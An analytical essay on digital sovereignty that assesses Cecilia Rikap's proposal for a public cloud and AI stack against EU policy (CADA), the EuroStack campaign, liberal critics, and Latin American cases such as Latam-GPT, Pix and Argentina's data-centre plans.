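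For a forthcoming project, Rikap and Stan counted 3,609 contracts and memorandums of understanding on AI or cloud technology between EU member states and Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The agreements are worth €10.8 billion in total, or about €3 million on average. Over two thirds are with Microsoft. Major Chinese companies had only 144. Purchases grew most in 2024 and 2025, when politicians were beginning to talk about sovereignty.

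The count supports Rikap's claim that dependence is still growing, but Rikap and Stan have not yet published the period it covers or how they found the agreements. Memorandums often include no commitment to spend money, so the average contract may be worth more than €3 million. Public bodies also buy a lot of software through resellers, and a search for the three companies' names could miss those purchases. The most useful missing figure is what the same governments spent with European suppliers. Without it, readers cannot tell whether the growth partly reflects a general move to the cloud, although that would not make the dependence any smaller.

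### Where the proposal stands

CADA is still a proposal, according to EPRS's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a European Parliament briefing updated on 18 November. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a summary of the file, confirms that Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, have an equal say. Either could still change the four levels. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported on 11 November that lawmakers were pushing to reduce dependence on foreign providers.

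Peters (2026), in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, presents the argument of CCIA, a technology trade association, that the law would discriminate against foreign companies. Verdi, Colville and Wierzbicka, in *Exit Strategy*, see promising elements in the EU package but want stricter safeguards to keep it from benefiting the dominant foreign firms. CCIA would be unlikely to object so strongly if the law left its top level open to American companies, so its objection is another reason to doubt Rikap and Stan's reading of that level.

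CADA resembles Rikap's programme in some ways. It would support a "EuroCloud Federation" through which public bodies share data centres and cloud services, and a catalogue of open European cloud tools. At least three countries would have to pool computing time for each priority project in frontier AI. Rikap and Stan welcome the sharing and the preference for open source. But a catalogue is much less than a public marketplace, and under the proposal existing EU programmes "may" fund the research but would not have to. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität*, reports that the Commission now puts industrial uses of AI ahead of developing powerful European models. She adds that the Commission's support for open source needs to be more binding.

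Rikap and the Commission disagree most about data centres. The Commission wants to triple Europe's capacity within five to seven years and speed up permits. Rikap wants governments to decide which uses of AI are socially necessary before building data centres for them. Under either programme, new data centres, including public ones, would face delays connecting to the electricity grid. Stokel-Walker cites an analysis by the think tank Ember that found average waits of seven to ten years for a connection in hubs such as Frankfurt and Dublin.

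### Caffarra's industrial EuroStack

Caffarra also found the June package disappointing, but she wants something very different. *The 'Sovereignty' Narratives That Don't Help Europe* (Caffarra, 2026) sets out the position of the EuroStack Initiative Foundation, which nearly 500 companies support. The foundation wants European suppliers to win a larger share of European demand, so that more of the income stays in Europe. Caffarra expects no central plan, because no single body is in charge, and says the project "must be a private initiative or bust". As signs of progress, she cites the decisions by Airbus to use the French cloud company Scaleway and by the Dutch central bank to use StackIt.

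Caffarra does not name Rikap, but her earlier essay *Again* argues directly against positions like Rikap's. Caffarra writes that governments can be good customers and patient investors but do not make products that people want to buy. She is uneasy even about the office software that the French, German and Dutch governments have developed for their own staff, because it competes with private suppliers. Those projects are some of the best evidence for Rikap's side, since they show public bodies producing usable software.

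Rikap objects to an industrial EuroStack because she thinks European companies would behave like the American ones they replaced. She told Stokel-Walker that Europe would then be "slightly better off, but it won't be enough". Caffarra thinks this worry is premature, because European suppliers are so small that none will have market power for years.

She is right about the present, since Schwarz and Scaleway cannot dictate terms to customers who can choose Microsoft. But if European suppliers remain fragmented, they will struggle to match the convenience that keeps customers on the American clouds, and any supplier that grows large enough to match it will have the kind of power Rikap fears. Conditions in public contracts, such as open standards and the right to switch suppliers, would be easier to set now than after one European supplier has become dominant.

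### The liberal objection and the price

Matthias Bauer of ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours open trade, thinks Caffarra's plan is already too protectionist. In *EuroStack's Hypocrisy*, he points out that several of the campaign's supporters run their own services on American clouds. He takes this as proof that a European-only cloud is unrealistic, but it is equally good evidence of the dependence those supporters complain about. He recommends that governments spread their purchases over several clouds and let European and foreign companies compete on equal terms. This would reduce lock-in, but a government that divided its work between Amazon and Microsoft would still be exposed to an order from the US government.

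Bauer estimates that closing the investment gap with the United States would take $157 billion a year in 2030 and $1.2 trillion a year by 2050. He also cites ECIPE research that broad limits on foreign technology in public purchasing could cost the EU €610 billion a year, nearly 4% of its economy. The investment estimates are for matching American companies across the whole sector, and the ECIPE estimate is for excluding them from most public contracts. CADA would exclude them only at its upper levels, and Rikap would let private companies keep buying what they like. But her rule that public bodies buy only through the public stack is closer than CADA to what ECIPE modelled, so the warning about higher costs and worse services applies more to her proposal than to the Commission's.

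Bauer also claims his approach could save governments up to €450 billion a year. Those savings would come from modernising public services with cloud software and AI, so a good European or public cloud could deliver some of them too.

The two best-known cost estimates for a European stack, €300 billion and €5 trillion, differ by a factor of almost 17. The lower figure comes from the Bertelsmann report, which was written to win support for the plan. Caffarra says it understates the cost of a complete replacement and also proves that such a plan is a non-starter. She has an interest in saying so, because her campaign wants private money and customers, and opponents had used the figure against the campaign. Stokel-Walker's article gives the higher figure as a possible cost of a fully European ecosystem but does not say who calculated it, so readers cannot judge that person's interest or method.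 In October 2026, a technology lobby group disputed the Commission's cost figures for CADA, as Hale reported in *Tech giants warn Europe ditching their cloud services could cost billions* (2026).

None of these figures covers the cost of Rikap's proposal. It would be cheaper than a fully European ecosystem in that Europe would keep buying foreign chips, but more expensive in that she also wants a public search engine and public social media. A finance minister cannot compare her plan with Caffarra's or Bauer's on cost until someone estimates the price of a first stage, such as a stack for hospitals.

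Zach Meyers of the think tank CERRE proposes a narrower strategy. He told Stokel-Walker that a European rival to Amazon's cloud is "pie in the sky", but that Europe has an advantage in industrial AI. He would fund several companies in a field and let the best one win. This is a fair challenge to Rikap's proposal for a single research agency, which would have no rival to expose its mistakes.

Rikap's latest position concedes little to these critics. In her October 2026 interview with the Green European Journal, she complained that companies make the important decisions about AI in private and that people lack a space to debate the alternatives. She also warned that attention to far-right figures such as Elon Musk can distract from the roots of corporate power. This focus on corporate power separates her from Europeans whose interest in sovereignty began with Trump, because a friendlier US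 president would weaken their reason for building a European cloud but not hers.

### Is Europe a periphery?

Rikap calls Europe a periphery, dependency theory's word for economies that hold a subordinate position in the world economy. Europeans supply data, and their universities help develop algorithms. American companies turn both into services that they rent back to Europe. Caffarra, who has little sympathy for Rikap's kind of politics, uses similar language when she says Europe should become less of a "digital colony".

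The label fits the cloud market but is misleading for Europe as a whole. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that advanced chipmakers cannot do without, so Europe has a chokepoint of its own. Its market is also large enough that Microsoft reorganised its European business to reassure governments there. Poor countries that rent the same services can rarely obtain such concessions. Rikap described Europe better in her earlier article on the public cloud, where she called it a lagging region, and the one with the scientific and technological foundation to attempt an alternative.

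## The Global South and cooperation among states, 2024 to 2026

Rikap's plan for a public stack grew out of a dispute in Brazil. In late August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court blocked the social network X, which had refused to suspend accounts that encouraged the rioters who invaded Congress, the presidential palace and the Supreme Court on 8 January 2023. X's owner, Elon Musk, and right-wing politicians called the block an attack on free speech. On 17 September, as the German broadcaster DW (2024) reported, more than 50 intellectuals from several countries, including Rikap, answered with an open letter, *Carta Pública Contra o Ataque das Big Techs à Soberania Digital* (2024).

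The signatories saw the quarrel over X as part of a wider effort by US companies to stop countries from setting their own digital policy. Brazil's president, Lula da Silva, had just said his government wanted to depend less on foreign data, AI and infrastructure. In the letter, the signatories told the companies to stop sabotaging those plans and asked the United Nations to work out basic rules for cross-border digital services. Thomas Piketty, Daron Acemoglu and Cristina Caffarra all signed it. Caffarra now opposes a state-led stack in Europe, but the letter defended Brazil's right to set its own digital policy and did not commit its signatories to public ownership.

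Critics saw the letter as a defence of censorship. Reason (2024), an American libertarian magazine, called "technological sovereignty" a euphemism for government control of online debate. In a counter-letter published in the Bet On It blog post *Against Censorship and Its Academic Supporters*, academics said they were dismayed that scholars would endorse silencing political opponents. The critics had a point about how the original letter combined the two issues, because a country can run its own data centres without the power to block a social network. The letter also named no case of a company sabotaging Brazil's cloud or AI plans. But the critics said little about those plans, which were the larger part of what the signatories were defending.

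Rikap's 2025 brief calls the Brazilian court's action against X the boldest enforcement of the law against a large technology company so far. After X got around the block by changing its network provider, the court imposed a daily fine of almost $1 million. X went back to its old provider the next day and later met some of the court's demands. Brazil won because it could do without X for a few weeks. A government whose hospitals and tax office run on Amazon's cloud could not block Amazon so easily, and this dependence is a better argument for Rikap's programme than anything in the letter.

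### Why build together

Many of the signatories had been studying Big Tech separately for years. After the letter they decided to write down an alternative, and in less than two months they collected the contributions that became the December 2024 roadmap.

In it, Rikap and colleagues argue that most states cannot afford a digital stack of their own, and that it is too late to build "islands" free of the technology giants. If ten countries each trained a general AI model, they would pay for much the same work ten times and use far more electricity, water and minerals than one shared project would. In 2025 Rikap added that parts of the stack tend towards monopoly, so a country that built a national version would probably end up with a powerful company of its own, as China did.

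The roadmap also suggests that shared public services could ease the debts of developing countries, which would then be under less pressure to export natural resources. It does not explain how. Presumably governments would spend fewer dollars on foreign software, but they would still need dollars for chips and servers, at least at the start.

For the long term, they propose a UN agency to bring together the scientists and engineers for a public cloud, modelled on the Universal Postal Union and the International Telecommunication Union. Those bodies are encouraging examples of rivals cooperating, but they mostly set common rules for networks that others own and run. An agency that helped to build data centres would need much more money, and its members would have to agree on where to put them.

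Rikap and her co-authors know that the UN is weak and divided. They complain that lobbying by Big Tech and its "state sponsors" kept the problem of dependence out of the Global Digital Compact, which governments adopted at the UN in September 2024. They therefore suggest starting with regional projects and, alongside the UN, a digital non-aligned movement, named after the Cold War movement of countries that joined neither the American nor the Soviet bloc. Members of the new movement would share basic non-profit digital services that they could not develop alone, and would push the UN to review technical standards that large companies have shaped in their favour.

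The roadmap calls on states to negotiate an agreement against digital surveillance that would also ban the use of digital technology to target and kill people, whether a state's own citizens or anyone else. It specifies no inspector or penalty, and the governments that most need restraining have the least reason to sign. The coalition could make signing a condition of using the shared services, but it would then have to judge its members' conduct. That could be awkward, because the roadmap also says that Western governments have no right to decide which states may pursue digital sovereignty.

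### Dependency theory with corporations at the centre

The roadmap does little to explain why some regions became dependent. Rikap (2026) draws on an older Latin American debate to explain this in *Teoría de la dependencia digital*.

In the 1950s and 1960s, modernisation theorists held that poor countries would become rich by following the path of Western economies. Dependency theorists replied that the same system made some countries rich and others poor. Khauaja (2026) sets out their reasoning in *La IA en el Sur Global*. Countries in the periphery sell raw materials and buy more valuable manufactured goods from countries in the centre, so value flows steadily towards the centre. Companies in the centre also own the technology that the periphery would need to change its position. Local elites often profit from the arrangement and help maintain it.

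Rikap keeps most of this, including the attention to local elites, but changes who is in the centre. In an interview quoted in Buitrago's *La nueva dependencia digital* (2026), she said that China is now partly in the centre, that Europe has slipped into the periphery, and that large corporations share the centre with the US and Chinese governments. In her book the corporations matter most. According to San Román's *Una lectura para la construcción de soberanía científica y tecnológica* (2026), Rikap attributes their lasting lead to their capacity to absorb new knowledge. They have more spare money and expertise than anyone else, so they can adopt a discovery made elsewhere and sell it before its inventors can build a rival business.

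Including Germany in the periphery helps explain why a German ministry and a Peruvian one can face the same supplier and much the same contract. It also loses some of the explanatory power of the original dependency theory, which sought to explain why Peru was poor. Dependence on cloud providers cannot explain that by itself, because Germany is dependent on them too.

Rikap uses the term twin extractivism for the taking of natural resources together with data and knowledge from the periphery. A data centre in a dry region uses local water and electricity, and the company that owns it may also sell services that the country's researchers helped develop and its users helped improve. Losing data differs from losing natural resources because a hospital still has its records after someone copies them, while lithium leaves the country when a company exports it. With data, the country loses income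 and control, and it can recover some of both by keeping its own copy and setting conditions on the use of the other. Control matters a great deal when, as San Román mentions, states rely on Google Trends, a record of what people search for, to make their own economic forecasts.

### Data centres in Argentina and Chile

The book opens with Argentina's president, Javier Milei, who said in July 2024 that his country had "everything, everything, everything" it needed to become one of four world centres of AI. Milei hopes cheap energy, water and the cold of Patagonia will attract technology companies to build data centres there. Rivero (2026), in *Crítica del libro*, reports that Rikap sees such data centres as enclaves that extract resources without producing real local development.

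*Reseña de Teoría de la dependencia digital* (Ferullo, 2026) summarises Rikap's case against the plan. Rikap considers it a lie that AI raises productivity more than electricity did, and a half-truth that Argentina has enough skilled people. She also accuses Milei of using talk of natural advantages to hide the fall in real wages. "Lie" is too strong for a forecast that nobody can yet check, especially after the progress AI has made in 2026. Her doubts about local benefit are better founded. A data centre employs many people during construction but few afterwards, so the country's gain depends largely on the taxes the owner pays and on who pays for the extra power supply.

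A government can negotiate those terms, for example by requiring the investor to fund new power lines or reserve some computing time for universities. Its bargaining position is weak, however, if it has already announced how badly it wants the investment. Liberal critics of dependency theory have long said that it underestimates the gains from trade and foreign investment, and a well-negotiated data centre would be an example of those gains.

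Argentina also has an alternative to private clouds for its own records. *Milei le entrega a Amazon y Google las bases de datos del Estado argentino* (Garriga, 2026) describes public bodies' growing use of private clouds, although a state-owned company already offers servers, storage and backups. A specialist quoted in the article thinks that company could host public websites, administrative files and health records. The largest tax databases and the national biometric register would have to move gradually.

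Rikap told El Cronista that while writing the book she realised that progressive governments in the region were making the same mistakes as the right. Her example in Chile is Gabriel Boric's government, which let foreign companies install and operate data centres. Yet in her 2025 brief she had recommended a tool from the same government as a model for Europe. It maps almost 80 environmental and social indicators and regulations for every square kilometre of the Antofagasta region, so that officials can keep data centres out of sensitive areas. The two positions are compatible because the tool helps officials decide where data centres can be built but does not affect who owns them or where the profits go.

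### Mercado Libre and Latam-GPT

Rikap sees Mercado Libre, the online marketplace founded in Argentina, as an intermediary, though politicians often cite it as proof that Latin America can produce technology giants. San Román reports that it runs entirely on Amazon's cloud and pays more as it grows. In Rivero's summary, it can afford this because it recovers the money from the small shops that sell through it or use its financial services. Rikap places the Brazilian retailer Magalu in the same position.

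Mercado Libre's rising payments to Amazon prove little, since a growing company also pays more for electricity. Better evidence would be the share of its income that goes to Amazon and whether it could switch to another supplier at a reasonable price, but the reviews report neither. Renting also allowed a Latin American company to expand without first building data centres. A small shop in Córdoba may be hurt more by Mercado Libre's fees than by Amazon's.

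Latam-GPT is a harder case because its makers share much of Rikap's aim. Chile and Brazil launched this language model in February 2026, with 60 institutions from 15 countries taking part. CENIA, the Chilean AI centre that developed it, presents it as an open, collaborative project that should represent the region's languages and culture better than foreign models do. Rikap told El Cronista that Amazon had representatives at the launch. She stresses that Amazon, Microsoft and Google sponsored the work and that CENIA trained the model on Amazon's cloud. In her view, a project that promised regional sovereignty has therefore deepened the region's dependence.

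CENIA does not appear to regard Amazon's part as a problem. *ILIA 2025* (2025), the regional AI index it produces with the UN's economic commission for Latin America, describes open collaboration as the region's route to AI. It also presents Amazon's cloud as a success story for keeping the courts working after a catastrophic flood in the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul. A public cloud would have to match that, which would require data centres far enough apart that one flood could not stop them all. This is a practical reason for neighbouring countries to share them.

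Who is right about Latam-GPT depends on what happens after training. If universities can download the model and run it on their own machines, they pay Amazon nothing to use it, and the region keeps the model. But the developers become dependent again when they want to train a better version. The project also shows how hard cooperation is, because 60 institutions pooled their data and expertise but still had to use Amazon's machines.

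### Protectionism and the WTO

San Román describes the book's programme as having three parts: digital protectionism, which Rikap considers necessary but insufficient; a public technological ecosystem, much like the stack in the roadmap; and cooperation among countries aligned with neither the United States nor China. Ferullo quotes Rikap's demand that states "break ties" with the digital giants and resist pressure from the governments allied with them.

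The roadmap warned that a new wave of technological nationalism would fail and make an already violent world worse. But it also called for tariffs to give domestic capacities room to develop, and preferred them to shutting foreign companies out of the national internet. These positions are compatible if a group of countries protects a shared public service whose code is open to all. If Brazil instead protects a Brazilian company and Argentina an Argentine one, the positions conflict, because each country would pay more to create the kind of firm that Rikap criticises.

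From the 1950s, many Latin American governments tried something similar, using tariffs and public investment to replace imported manufactures with local ones. Khauaja notes that this policy suffered from a lack of technological capacity, dependence on foreign capital and resistance from local elites tied to that capital. A tariff on cloud services would immediately raise costs for start-ups and hospitals, while the public alternative might take years to arrive, so it would make more sense to introduce the tariff after the first public services were working.

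When the roadmap was written, World Trade Organization members were still observing a moratorium, first agreed in 1998, on customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software and films. Rikap and her colleagues wanted governments to press for its end. It has since ended, though apparently not through any campaign of theirs. The World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) reports that it expired on 30 March 2026, at a ministerial conference in Cameroon. Members could not agree on how long to extend it, according to Bloomberg Law's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026). GS Times' *WTO-MC14 fails to renew e-commerce moratorium* names Brazil and Turkey as the countries that blocked renewal. A later meeting of the WTO's General Council also ended without a decision, Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports.

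Many countries have already given up the new freedom. PwC (2026) counts 66 WTO members, with about 70% of world trade, that are going ahead with a separate agreement on electronic commerce that bans such duties among them. The sides in the dispute over this agreement bear little relation to how Rikap groups countries. The United States has joined Brazil and India in questioning the agreement's status, while China and Singapore defend it, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026).

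Even countries that are free to impose digital tariffs may not do so soon, because the tariffs are difficult to collect, as IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026) points out. Customs officers cannot count downloads the way they count containers. A tariff might also miss a company that serves Brazilian customers from a data centre in Brazil, and it could encourage foreign companies to build more of the data centres that Rikap calls enclaves.

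The roadmap was wrong that the moratorium stopped countries from taxing digital imports. The moratorium covered only customs duties, so governments could still apply ordinary domestic taxes to foreign digital services. One Argentine province did so for years while the moratorium was in force.

### What governments have already tried

That province is Buenos Aires, whose 2019 tax law extended its tax on gross income to digital services sold by companies based abroad. The tax raised $14.5 million in four years, or roughly 20 US cents a year for each of the province's about 17 million people. Rikap values it mainly as a precedent, and other provinces have since copied it, most recently Santa Fe in July 2025. At the present rate, the tax might pay for a few small AI models that answer questions about public services, but it would not pay for a cloud. A much higher rate could bring tariff threats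 like those Donald Trump has made against the EU.

Pix, an instant payment system that Brazil's central bank developed and manages, is the most successful public platform in Rikap's collection. It spread quickly through the population and later became part of the payment app Google Wallet. Rikap thinks this confirms the roadmap's warning about public payment systems built in isolation.

But Google does not own the system it joined, and the central bank still runs it. Google now sits between the payer and the payment, and may be able to see what people buy. The central bank could limit that with rules on what payment apps may record. Pix therefore supports the warning only in part. Brazil built one working layer by itself, which counts against treating the plan as all or nothing.

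Uruguay has taken a different approach, starting with its network. ANTEL, the state-owned telecommunications company, built the network that now brings the internet to 94% of households, and 99% of those have fibre. The governing party's programme would turn ANTEL into a digital company that stores public data and provides digital services to the state. This is close to Rikap's suggestion to start with existing public firms, and ANTEL already has engineers, buildings and a customer. However, Uruguay is a small country, and ANTEL's record of connecting homes does not yet show that it can host a ministry's main systems or run the databases and AI tools that make commercial clouds hard to leave.

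### Money, skills and rival governments

Montufar (2026) argues in *La trampa de la soberanía digital* that the surest way for countries to stay a generation behind is for each to build its own AI infrastructure, as he says the UN wants. Rikap could agree with much of that, since she also opposes separate national stacks. Sharing infrastructure reduces what each country pays, but countries with small research budgets would still have a small combined budget compared with those of the companies they want to replace. The money would go furthest on storage, backups and narrow AI tools, where being a generation behind does less harm.

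Rikap herself has pointed out the shortage of skilled people. If Argentina has too few specialists for Milei's data centres, it also has too few for a public cloud, which would require developing its own software as well. Rikap and colleagues propose that governments pay for specialist training in return for a long commitment to public work. This is sensible but slow, and engineers who can earn dollars working remotely for a foreign company may not accept the terms.

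Politics could be harder to overcome than either. Argentina and Brazil would be natural partners in a South American stack, but Milei is courting the companies that Lula wants Brazil to depend on less. An election can reverse either policy, while a shared cloud needs steady funding for decades. A treaty would offer some protection, as would a design that let each country keep running its own part if another left. Joint ownership would not help, because a government can stop paying without taking control of the system.

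When El Cronista asked Rikap whether any state had achieved real digital sovereignty, she answered, "There isn't one." Pressed for examples to learn from, she asked why people always need to see whether someone else has already tried a different idea and succeeded. Logically she is right, because no new institution could begin if each needed a precedent. But a finance minister will want to know whether the parts work before paying for the whole. Rikap seemed to accept this in 2025, when she gave her European readers a list of policies to learn from that included Pix, ANTEL and the Buenos Aires tax.
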